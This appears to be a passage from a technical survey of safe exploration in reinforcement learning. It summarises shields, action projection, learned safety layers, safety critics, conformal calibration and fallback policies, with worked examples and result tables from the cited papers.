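The final policies of these three algorithms had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 without a filter, and zero in every row with one. The penalty helped PPO with replacement but made little difference to TD3 and SAC. Masking did well with TD3 (−0.16) but poorly with PPO (−0.43). Many of the differences between filters are small compared with the variation between episodes, so the ranking may not carry over to other tasks.

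Recording the executed action was the worst choice for PPO with either filter. PPO is an *on-policy* algorithm and assumes that its data come from its current policy. An action chosen by the filter breaks this assumption. TD3 and SAC are *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. They warn that a penalty may need careful tuning on other tasks or may fail, because an agent can find unintended ways to raise its reward.

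Projection makes the smallest change to each action, but with SAC and no penalty it altered 52% of the quadrotor's actions, compared with 5% for random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting an action onto the border of the safe set often leaves few safe actions for the next step, and that after several unsafe proposals in a row there may be hardly any left. Small numerical errors could then make the optimisation problem unsolvable, so they had to reuse an earlier solution or switch to a cautious controller. They suggest that future methods project actions to a point some way inside the border.

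### Filters that work from images

The filters so far need the exact position of every hazard, which is available from a simulator but not from a camera. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) addressed this by training an object detector before the agent starts learning. They generated the training images by pasting one picture of each relevant object onto a single background at different positions and angles. During reinforcement learning, the detector estimates where the objects are, and a monitor that they verified with a theorem prover checks the agent's action. If the action is unsafe, the filter picks a safe one at random.

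The filter has to know the positions only of objects that matter for safety. The agent itself sees the whole image, so it can learn to collect rewards from objects that the detector does not recognise. Hunt and colleagues tested this in four simple simulated environments, with PPO as the learning algorithm:

| Task | Violations without filter | Violations with filter | Reward without filter | Reward with filter |
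|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow a car at a set distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, the reward encourages unsafe behaviour. When the agent hits an obstacle, new objects to clean up replace it, so the agent can gain reward by hitting obstacles. The filter prevents this because it does not depend on the reward. Both agents struggled with this task and the goal task, so those results are weak evidence about whether the filter limits a skilled agent.

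The guarantee holds only if the detector's error never exceeds a known distance, every episode starts in a safe state from which a safe action is always available, and the models of the environment and of the agent's possible behaviour include everything that can happen. If the detector's error is at most 0.1 metres, the monitor can treat an obstacle at 2 metres as if it were at 1.9. This margin doesn't help if the detector misses the obstacle altogether. Hunt and colleagues concede that absolute safety is hard to establish when the perception system is untrusted. Their test images were simple, and dirt on a lens or an unfamiliar object could cause much larger errors.

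### Whether a filter rules out the best policy

Oh and colleagues show that preventing an agent from ever trying certain actions need not leave it with a worse policy. They define a *perfect* filter φ as one that leaves an action unchanged if that action is certain to keep the system in the largest possible recoverable set, and otherwise replaces it with an action that is. For the agent, the filter is part of the environment. If the agent proposes action a in state s, it receives the reward r(s, φ(s, a)), and the next state also depends on φ(s, a).

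Every policy that only takes safe actions passes through a perfect filter unchanged, so the filtered agent can still match the best safe policy. It cannot do better, because everything that comes out of the filter is safe. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best result of any safe policy. More precisely, if the agent learns a policy whose value is within ε of the best in the filtered environment, then running that policy through the same filter gives

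$$V^{\text{exec}}(s) \ge V^{*}_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon$$

for every recoverable state s, where V^exec is the value of the policy with the filter and V*_safe is the highest value any safe policy can achieve. An algorithm that is certain to converge in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one.

The proof requires training to start inside the recoverable set, rewards to be bounded, and the dynamics, the rewards and the filter to stay the same over time. A filter based on a growing safe region, as in the previous section, changes until the region stops growing, so the proof does not cover it before then. The hardest condition to meet is that the filter be perfect. The barrier function that made the car brake at half strength was not perfect, because it blocked a safe action, and an agent behind it might never learn the fastest safe way to drive. The theorem also compares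 the agent only with safe policies. If the most rewarding policy is unsafe, the filter will correctly exclude it.

Hunt and colleagues proved in 2020 that a learning algorithm combined with their filter converges to the safe policy with the highest reward. Oh and colleagues present their own, related theorem as the first of its kind. They say that earlier studies of optimality did not identify the largest recoverable set, and that without it a filter may be safe but too restrictive.

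Their experiments used two driving tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The agent receives more than 40 continuous observations and has no model of the dynamics. They could not calculate a perfect filter for a system of this size, so they trained an approximate one in a simulator. In one version, a neural network directly classifies each state as safe or unsafe. In the other, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by a cautious policy, and allows the action only if the car can stop safely within a fixed number of steps.

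Across five runs per task, the version that simulates ahead had no violations. The version that relies on the network's output had some, though fewer than either unfiltered method. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In a task that rewarded fast driving around a circle inside a square wall, the agent whose filter simulated ahead learned much faster and ended with a higher reward than all the others. This is probably because fast driving often leads to the wall, so the filter prevented many useless attempts. The filter made less difference in the other task, driving to a goal, where the direct route was often safe anyway.

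These results support the view that filters do little harm to learning, but they do not test the theorem, because neither filter is perfect. The violation counts also cover only the driving policy's training, after the filter was ready. Krasowski and colleagues likewise found that filtered agents started with higher rewards and converged about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster. However, they note that an unfiltered agent may sometimes learn more about its environment by trying unsafe actions.

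### When the model is wrong or too large

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the car's brakes have worn, so that they slow it at 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in the filter's model. At 45 metres from the wall and 20 m/s, the filter still calculates that the car can stop in time, so it doesn't intervene. But even if the car brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

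Widening the model to allow for its errors makes the filter more cautious, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that it can become so conservative that a vehicle stays at the side of the road forever. In traffic, few actions are safe no matter what other drivers do, so designers often settle for a weaker standard, which may require only that the vehicle obey the law and not count collisions that another driver makes unavoidable.

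The other limit is size. Krasowski and colleagues consider shields built from temporal logic practical only for small, discrete state spaces, because the work of constructing them grows exponentially. Alshiekh and colleagues partly address this concern. They point out that the work depends on the rule and a simplified model of the environment, so the shield can ignore anything that doesn't affect safety. The water tank's shield, for example, needs only the water level and the valve's recent settings, however complicated the heater is. This helps only if someone can find a simplified model that still includes every danger.

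Krasowski and colleagues screened 620 papers and found 47 on methods that guarantee safety throughout training and deployment. Most of the recent ones only address stabilizing a system or steering it to a goal past obstacles, and few involve complex systems or real-world use. Building a filter that blocks unsafe actions also takes expert knowledge of verification, and these methods require a model that covers the relevant dangers.

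## Learned safety layers and safety critics

When nobody can write down a model of the dangers, a safety filter can sometimes learn from data instead. A *safety layer* learns to predict how one action changes a measured quantity, such as temperature. A *safety critic* learns to predict how likely an action is to cause a violation later. Both work in systems too complicated for a shield, but their guarantees are weaker because their predictions can be wrong.

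### Correcting an action with a linear model

Dalal and colleagues built such a layer to enforce limits in every state the agent visits. They call each limited quantity a *safety signal*. Their layer does not model the whole system. It predicts only how each signal changes over a single step:

$$\bar{c}_i(s') \approx \bar{c}_i(s) + g(s; w_i)^{\top} a$$

Here c̄_i(s) is the current value of signal i, s′ is the next state and a is the action. The vector g contains the sensitivities, which measure how strongly each component of the action raises or lowers the signal. A small neural network with weights w_i computes g from the state, so the sensitivities can vary between states, but for any given state the prediction is linear in the action. The network learns from recorded steps, regardless of which person or program chose the actions.

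If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the layer projects the policy's proposed action μ(s) onto the closest action that meets the limit. With only one limit in play, the answer is a formula:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{g^{\top}\mu(s) + \bar{c}(s) - C}{g^{\top}g}\right\}, \qquad a^{*} = \mu(s) - \lambda g$$

Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 0.9 and the sensitivity is 0.5. If the policy proposes an action of 1, the layer predicts a signal of 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, which is 0.4 above the limit. The multiplier λ is therefore 0.4 / 0.5² = 1.6, and the corrected action is 1 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, which lowers the predicted signal to 0.9. If the policy had proposed 0.1, the predicted signal would have been 0.85 and the layer would have left the action unchanged.

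The calculation takes almost no time and works with any learning algorithm for continuous actions. Dalal and colleagues first tried a nonlinear network that took the state and action as input. It also corrected unsafe actions, but it had to find each correction iteratively, which was slow and numerically unstable.

### Zero violations in four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks. In two, the agent sets a ball's velocity so that it follows a moving target, in one dimension or in three. In the other two, it steers a spaceship to a fixed target with thrusters, either between two parallel walls or inside a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends if the ball leaves its box or the ship's bow touches a wall. They trained the agents with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

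"Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces" compares the safety layer with DDPG given a penalty for coming close to a boundary, testing six widths for the penalised zone. With every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation, and the best width differed between tasks with no clear pattern. With the safety layer, there were no violations in any run of any task. The layer also sped up learning, and on the spaceship tasks it was the only version that learned at all. The ship earns a reward only at the target and restarts after each crash, so an agent that never crashes has more time to find the target.

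The count of zero violations depends partly on how Dalal and colleagues measured it. They counted violations in evaluation episodes, one after each training episode. Such episodes usually omit exploration noise, so the count can miss violations that the noise causes during training. If the safety layer acts after the noise is added, it corrects the noisy action too, but episodes without noise cannot show whether this correction works.

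The count also leaves out the unsafe random episodes that supplied the layer's training data. Varied data mattered more than accurate predictions. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the signals more accurately, but the layer protected the agent less well. Logs from a plant that always runs in much the same way may also have too little variety.

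The layer's limits also included a safety margin. The ball's box ran from 0 to 1 in each direction, but the layer's limits were 0.1 and 0.9. For the spaceship, the margin was 0.05 in a corridor of width 1. The ball or spaceship could therefore exceed the layer's limit by up to the margin without a recorded violation.

The formula also assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time. Suppose the ball is in a corner where two signals are both 0.8, and each part of the action affects a different one with a sensitivity of 0.5. The policy proposes (1, 1), so both predictions are 1.3. The formula corrects only for the limit with the largest multiplier, which gives (0.2, 1) and leaves the second prediction at 1.3. Dalal and colleagues report no problems near corners. They suggest treating the smaller of two wall distances as a single signal, which gave similar results in a rough test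 on the simplest task.

Above all, the agent must be able to avoid danger within a few steps. The earlier car approaches a wall at 20 m/s, makes ten decisions a second and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It covers 2 metres per step, and full braking shortens a step by only 2.5 centimetres. At 30 metres from the wall, the layer predicts a distance of 28 metres and does nothing, although the car can no longer stop in time. Once the predicted position is 1 metre inside the wall, the formula gives a required braking rate of 200 m/s², forty times the car's maximum. A slack of 40 metres would prevent the crash, but it would also keep a slow car 40 metres from the wall.

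*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes a more recent layer that keeps a drone's acceleration within an ellipsoid. In one test, the controller kept learning while flying through mazes it had not seen before. About two thirds of the accelerations it proposed were outside the ellipsoid, but every acceleration the drone applied was inside it. The benefit of training with the layer depended on the amount of data. With the smallest training set, the drone reached its goal 102 times when it was trained with the layer and 60 times when the layer was added after training. With larger training sets, adding the layer after training worked better.

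### Critics that look further ahead

A safety critic can in principle detect the car's dead end. It estimates Q_C(s, a), the probability of a later violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It learns this estimate much as Q-learning learns values, counting each violation as 1. An accurate critic would assign the car at 30 metres a risk of 1, whatever the car did next.

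Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, developed a method that needs no model, safe seed or fallback policy. The agent receives only a binary signal when a violation occurs, which also ends the episode. They concede that such an agent must commit some violations before it can learn, so they try to keep the number low. They also describe Dalal and colleagues' method as unsafe during training. That description fits the random episodes that supplied the safety layer's data, but not the later run, in which the layer was active from the start.

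To keep the critic cautious, Bharadhwaj and colleagues train it to overestimate risk. It minimises

$$\alpha\left(-\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q_C(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q_C(s,a) - y)^2\right]$$

where D is the stored data and y is the usual learning target, computed from the observed cost and the estimate for the next state. The last term fits the critic to the data. The first two raise its estimates for actions the current policy π favours and lower them for actions that are common in the data. The weight α controls the strength of this effect.

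If the critic stored a separate number for every state and action, the loss would be lowest when each estimate equaled y + α(π/β − 1), where y is the target and π and β are the probabilities of the action under the policy and in the data. Suppose 20% of the stored actions in some state are "accelerate" and 80% are "hold speed", while the current policy chooses each half the time. The target risks are 10% for accelerating and 5% for holding speed. With α = 0.05, the estimate for accelerating rises to 17.5%, but the estimate for holding speed falls to about 3.1%. The policy's average estimated risk still rises, from 7.5% to about 10.3%.

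The critic is therefore cautious on average, but *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) points out that it can underestimate the risk of a particular action. A filter that checks actions one at a time needs a critic that doesn't underestimate the risk of any action.

During exploration, the agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if the estimated risk is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate, so the filter can let through an action it has rated unsafe. The threshold depends on the recent record:

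$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\left(\chi - \hat{V}_C\right)$$

Here χ is the permitted probability of a violation per episode and V̂_C is the observed rate in the previous batch of episodes. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, a rate of 1% gives a threshold of 0.0002. A rate of 5% gives a negative threshold, which no probability can meet, so the agent always takes the candidate with the lowest estimate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of a violation after each policy update is at most

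$$\chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate and δ limits how much one update may change the policy. The quantity ε_C is the largest amount by which the updated policy shifts the expected risk in any state. With their settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400 times ε_C. If ε_C takes its worst possible value of 2, the term is 2,800, which says nothing about a probability. The overestimate Δ would have to be about 28 to cancel it, but the critic's estimates cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only if ε_C is very small, below about 0.00007 for the term to stay under 0.1.

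The experiments are better evidence. They covered five simulated tasks. In two, different kinds of vehicle avoided traps. In another two, a robot arm pushed a block without toppling it or without pushing it over a boundary. In the fifth, a four-legged robot walked without falling. The method's violation rate was up to 50% lower than that of earlier methods, and its reward was similar or better. Constrained policy optimisation and a critic made of 20 networks also eventually came close to zero violations per episode, but took longer. A stricter limit χ led to fewer violations and slower learning.

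Even with χ set to zero, training produced "quite a few failures" because the critic was still inaccurate early on. The violation rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Early failures may be acceptable when they only topple a block, but a robot that can survive only one fall would not last that many episodes.

### Where the critic has no data

A critic learns from states and actions the agent has already tried, but exploration leads to new ones. In a new state, the critic's estimate depends on how the network generalises, and the existing data can't correct it if it is wrong. *SHAPO* (2026) describes visits to such poorly known states as inevitable early in training.

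Choosing the candidate action with the lowest estimated risk can make this worse, because it favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose 100 candidates each have a true risk of 10%, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The lowest estimate will then be about 0% on average. Errors for similar actions are usually similar, which weakens this effect but means the critic may be wrong about all the candidates at once.

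A common remedy is to estimate the critic's uncertainty as well as the risk. The critic in *SEVI* (2026) estimates both at once, and a recovery policy replaces the proposed action if either is too high. *SHAPO* makes the policy update itself pessimistic, which in its tests improved safety more than applying the same technique to the critic. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an uncertainty score that rises in every unusual-looking scene may cause too many interventions. It recommends checking whether the score is higher just before a violation than in harmless unfamiliar states.

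The critic usually needs examples of violations too. If the data contains none, a critic that predicts no violations anywhere fits it perfectly. SQRL, a method introduced in the 2020 paper *Learning to be Safe*, collects these examples in a separate phase before the agent starts its real task. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that the agent visits both safe and unsafe states in this phase. *Learning to be Safe* reports a fall rate of only 1% during later learning in one simulated environment. This figure excludes falls in the first phase, which a designer can accept if that phase runs in a simulator.

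As the agent becomes safer, violations become rare in the recent data, and the critic may become worse at identifying them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) therefore stores unsafe transitions separately and keeps training the critic on them.

A safety critic can learn from warning signs in place of some violations. In the trap tasks, a vehicle "dies" only after 25 steps inside traps. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues let the critic learn from every step in a trap, it could detect danger before the vehicle died. In another test, giving the critic 1,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe before training also reduced violations. Safety layers benefit similarly, because they can learn from temperature readings how an action heats a room long before anything overheats.

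With enough prior knowledge, an agent may need no violations at all. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, study a system whose state drifts in an unknown way while a controller pushes against the drift. They prove that no controller can guarantee zero violations from a single reading, even if it knows exactly how its actions affect the state. But a very short history is enough, even if the controller knows only the direction of each effect and a range for its strength. The controller uses two successive readings to work out where the state is heading under the last action, then changes that action enough to turn the state away from danger. The proof requires actions that can push the state in every direction, so it does not cover the car, whose brakes change its speed and affect its position only later.

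### Calibrated estimates

Researchers have recently tried to measure how wrong a learned estimate can be and allow for the error, usually with *conformal prediction*. Suppose a filter predicts a robot's distance from danger, and engineers compare 99 predictions with the true distances. They rank the results by how far each prediction overstated the distance, and the 90th smallest overstatement is 0.3 metres. If the filter subtracts 0.3 metres from its next prediction, there is at least a 90% chance that the true distance is no smaller than the corrected value. This holds for any neural network, but a poor one needs a larger correction.

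The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration data, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes, so a particular set may give a lower rate. Accurate predictions alone also do not guarantee safety. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) combines conformal prediction with a barrier function, but in one of its results the allowance for errors can push the guaranteed value below zero, where the system may be unsafe.

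The main difficulty for exploration is that the new case must come from the same source as the calibration data. A learning agent breaks this condition because it changes its policy and moves into new states. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which certifies whole policies, lists training that changes over time as one violation of its assumptions.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, avoid this condition by adjusting the margin during operation. Their filter uses a learned version of the Hamilton–Jacobi value, which is positive in states it considers recoverable. If the value predicted for the proposed action, minus a margin, is too low, a learned safe policy takes over. After each step, the filter checks its prediction against a new estimate based on the next observation. A *miss* occurs if the prediction was too high by more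 than the margin. The filter then updates a number α_t, which sets the margin for the next step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and λ is the size of the adjustment. A lower α_t means a wider margin. With a target of 20% and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01, so these changes cancel out at one miss every five steps. If α_t starts at 0.2, the proof limits misses to at most 217 in the first 1,000 steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It allows a miss at any step and does not certify that the safe policy is actually safe.

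They tested the filter on a simulated car that had to drive to goals past obstacles using only camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Controller | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 50% target | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
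| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With the adaptive margin, the car took between a seventh and two fifths as many unsafe steps as with a fixed threshold, and the safe policy took over about as often. With either kind of filter, the car missed most of the goals it would otherwise have reached. The first column counts steps at which the learned value was negative, not collisions, so an error in the learned function could cause both the filter and the count to miss real danger. The task policy had also finished learning before the test, so the experiment does not show how well the filter works with a policy that is still changing.

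*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a changing policy more directly, using data from a policy already known to be safe to calculate how far a new, untested policy may depart from it. The method provably keeps risk within a tolerance the user sets, even with finite data, and does not require the user to choose the right type of model. In experiments ranging from question answering to biomolecular engineering, agents could explore safely from the start of deployment, and this sometimes improved their performance. The designer must still supply the safe policy and accept some risk.

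Calibration can also require safety violations. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot must handle a bottle without spilling it, and a fallback controller takes over when a spill seems likely. The switching threshold comes from recorded spills. Under the standard conformal formula, a finite threshold that misses at most 5% of spills requires at least 19 recorded spills, and one that misses at most 1% requires at least 99.

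## Handing control to a fallback policy

When a safety filter rejects an action, replacing only that action may not be enough if escaping the danger takes many steps, so some methods hand control to a fallback policy. The learning policy may take any action after which the fallback could still keep the system safe. The fallback must take over before the learning policy takes any other action, because that action could lead to a state from which no policy can keep the system safe.

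A weaker fallback must take over earlier. The car from the earlier examples, driving at 20 m/s, needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². If its fallback brakes at only half that strength, the car needs 80 metres, so the fallback must take over at least that far from the wall. The car stays safe, but the learning policy never gets to drive at 20 m/s any closer to the wall. A given fallback can bring the agent to safety from only some of the recoverable states, and the agent can explore only those states.

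### A gas turbine and its old controller

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach for industrial plants and tested it on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but too much causes a humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine. At each step the agent lowers the fuel level f by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05, and the humming h changes to

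$$h_{t+1} = \max\left\{2 f_{t+1} h_t,\; f_{t+1}/5\right\}$$

Humming grows while the fuel level is above 0.5. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and a reward below −1 counts as a violation.

Many states in this simulation look harmless, but the agent can't avoid reaching an unsafe state from them. Suppose the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 1, which gives a reward of about 3.2. Even if the agent lowers the fuel at every step from then on, the humming keeps growing, and the reward falls to about −1.6 at the sixth step. If the humming starts at 0.7 instead, the same manoeuvre never brings the reward below −0.83. At a fuel level of 0.9, the agent has to start lowering the fuel before the humming exceeds about 0.73.

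Hans and colleagues' *safety function* estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a certain action and then followed the fallback policy. The agent learns this function from exploration data by fitting a curve to nearby points, and tries only actions with an acceptable estimate. If it reaches an unknown state where it cannot choose a safe action, the fallback leads it back to a known area. To avoid moving too far at once, the agent explores in levels, trying every action it considers safe on one level before going on to the next.

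Hans and colleagues tried two fallbacks. One was a fixed rule that raises the fuel at levels up to 0.4 and lowers it above that, to represent a plant's existing controller. The other was learned from 324 steps recorded by a teacher. Because maximising the total reward can favour a violation, they changed the update to maximise the lowest reward still to come:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'}\,\min\left\{r(s,a,s'),\; \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\right\}$$

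The agent explored large parts of the state space without a violation in both experiments, and one learning algorithm found the optimal policy from either set of data. With the learned fallback, the agent explored less. The teacher's record was short, so the fallback was not as safe as possible, and the safety function rejected actions sooner than necessary. The safety function also had no error estimate. Hans and colleagues left that problem to future work, along with larger state spaces and a test on a real plant.

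### Learning to undo

A robot in a laboratory often has no existing controller to fall back on. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one while the agent learns its task. A *forward policy* attempts the task, and a *reset policy* then tries to return the agent to where it started. Before the forward policy takes each action, the algorithm checks the reset policy's value estimate for that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over immediately (an *early abort*).

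This is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety as the ability to return. They plan the way back with a model, while this agent learns it by practice. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more states, so the forward policy can go further before an abort.

If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the algorithm treats the agent as stuck and requests a *hard reset*, meaning that a person would have to restore the environment. In a small grid world, raising the abort threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated task where an arm can push a puck out of reach, the agent needed half as many hard resets as an ordinary agent and eventually earned the same reward. A simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time in states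 it could not leave.

The value estimates may be wrong in states the agent hasn't visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained a group of networks and compared three rules for when to abort. Under the pessimistic rule, the agent aborts if any network's estimate is too low. Under the optimistic rule, it aborts only if all the estimates are too low, and under the third, it aborts if their average is. In the grid world, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and at high thresholds the other two failed to solve the task. In the robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference.

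The method reduces hard resets but does not prevent them. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their algorithm also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. All their experiments were in simulation, where the program can check exactly whether the agent is back at the start.

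### Learning to recover from recorded accidents

Returning all the way to the start can be slow or impractical. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a *recovery policy* that only has to reach a nearby low-risk state. A safety critic estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead, choosing actions that lower the estimated risk.

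Both the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations before the agent starts its task. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these by placing the agent in various spots and steering it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a robot arm must pull out one block without toppling others. There, they guided the arm to the block and added noise to its movements. They used 20,000 recorded steps for the block task, but 1,000 were enough for good results. The method did much worse without this first phase. Performance fell far less when the critic and the recovery policy went through this phase but stopped learning once the task began.

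The task policy learns from the actions it proposed, even when the recovery policy acted in its place. Otherwise it would not learn that a risky proposal leads to a detour, and might keep making it. When Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the executed actions instead, the agent rarely completed the block task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to each. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in six simulated tasks. It did three times better on a real surgical robot, which had to use camera images to guide its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacle. However, the ratio does not show how much harm was done. An agent with 100 successes and 10 violations scores about 9.2, and so does one with 1,000 successes and 108 violations.

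In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the switch came too late or the recovery policy was not good enough to escape. Recovery policies that planned with a learned model did much better on the block tasks than those that only followed the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

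### Judging the fallback instead of the learner

A critic can also cause a switch too soon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a novice driver who has left the road several times on narrow lanes and concludes that narrow lanes are dangerous. The same lanes are safe to practise on with an expert in the car who can take over in time. They argue that the critic in Recovery RL makes the novice's mistake because it estimates risk from what the task policy would do next, although Thananjeyan and colleagues define that critic for the task and recovery policies combined. Their own critic estimates the risk if the recovery policy takes over after the proposed action.

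With a perfect recovery policy and no randomness, this estimate is zero for every action that avoids a dead end. If every dead end leads to a violation within H steps, the estimate for an action that enters one is at least γ^H, so γ^H is used as the threshold. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the threshold is 0.35, and the critic can be fairly inaccurate and still separate the two cases. With H = 40, the threshold drops to about 0.015, and a small error can make the critic mistake one case for the other.

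Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with an unconstrained agent on tasks from Safety Gym, ending each episode at the first violation:

| Task | Violations in training, unconstrained | Recovery RL | Dead-end version | Final reward, unconstrained | Recovery RL | Dead-end version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 | 311 | 119 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 | 92 | 86 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 |
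| PointGoal1 | 12,375 | 408 | 236 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 | 546 | 706 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The dead-end version had fewer violations in four of the five tasks and much higher rewards in three. It intervened far less often, which is probably why its task policy learned more. Neither version came close to zero violations, and the counts leave out those in the recorded data. Zhang and colleagues collected that data from a million steps of training an unconstrained agent and another million of random actions, keeping only the last 100 steps before each violation. As the table shows, unconstrained training broke the constraints thousands of times, so these results are useful to a designer who can collect the violations in a simulator.

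The fallback did not depend on the task policy, so Zhang and colleagues could also attach it to policies trained without it. On PointGoal1, the unconstrained policy had a violation in 75% of test episodes. With the dead-end version's fallback, it had none in 500 episodes, and its reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. With Recovery RL's fallback, it had violations in 12% of episodes, and its reward fell to 5.5.

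### Guarantees that depend on the switch

None of these learned fallbacks comes with a guarantee that holds when the critic is wrong. Wendl and colleagues discuss two other algorithms with stronger theory, SAILR and MASE, alongside their own. SAILR, from 2021, treats every takeover by the fallback as the end of the episode, which discourages the learning policy from causing one. According to Wendl and colleagues, the guarantee on SAILR's final policy requires takeovers to become vanishingly rare, but the theory doesn't establish when that happens.

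MASE, from 2023, limits the danger of individual states with high probability. It assumes an emergency stop that can in effect freeze the system in any state. A rover on level ground may have something like this, but a helicopter in flight or a car at 20 m/s does not. For such systems, this assumption removes the hardest part of the problem, reaching a safe state from a fast-moving one.

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, needs no such stop. It starts with a fallback policy π̂, called the *prior policy*, that is known to be safe but need not be good at the task. The agent has a cost budget d for each episode and learns a model of the dynamics with an estimate of its own uncertainty, σ_n. It uses the model to calculate a pessimistic cost for taking an action and then following the fallback to the end:

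$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\,\middle|\, s_0=s,\, a_0=a\right]$$

The true worst case would be the highest cost under any model that fits the data, which is intractable to compute. Wendl and colleagues prove that adding a penalty for uncertainty gives a number at least as high if λ is large enough. At step t, the learning policy may act only if

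$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau}c(s_\tau,a_\tau) + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The first term is the cost already incurred, and the second is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. If their sum reaches the budget, the fallback takes over and keeps control until the episode ends.

Suppose a race car has a budget of 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, and its episode goes as follows:

| Step | Cost so far | Pessimistic future cost | After discounting | Total | In control |
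|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Learning policy |
| 5 | 2.00 | 4 | 2.36 | 4.36 | Learning policy |
| 6 | 2.59 | 5 | 2.66 | 5.25 | Fallback |

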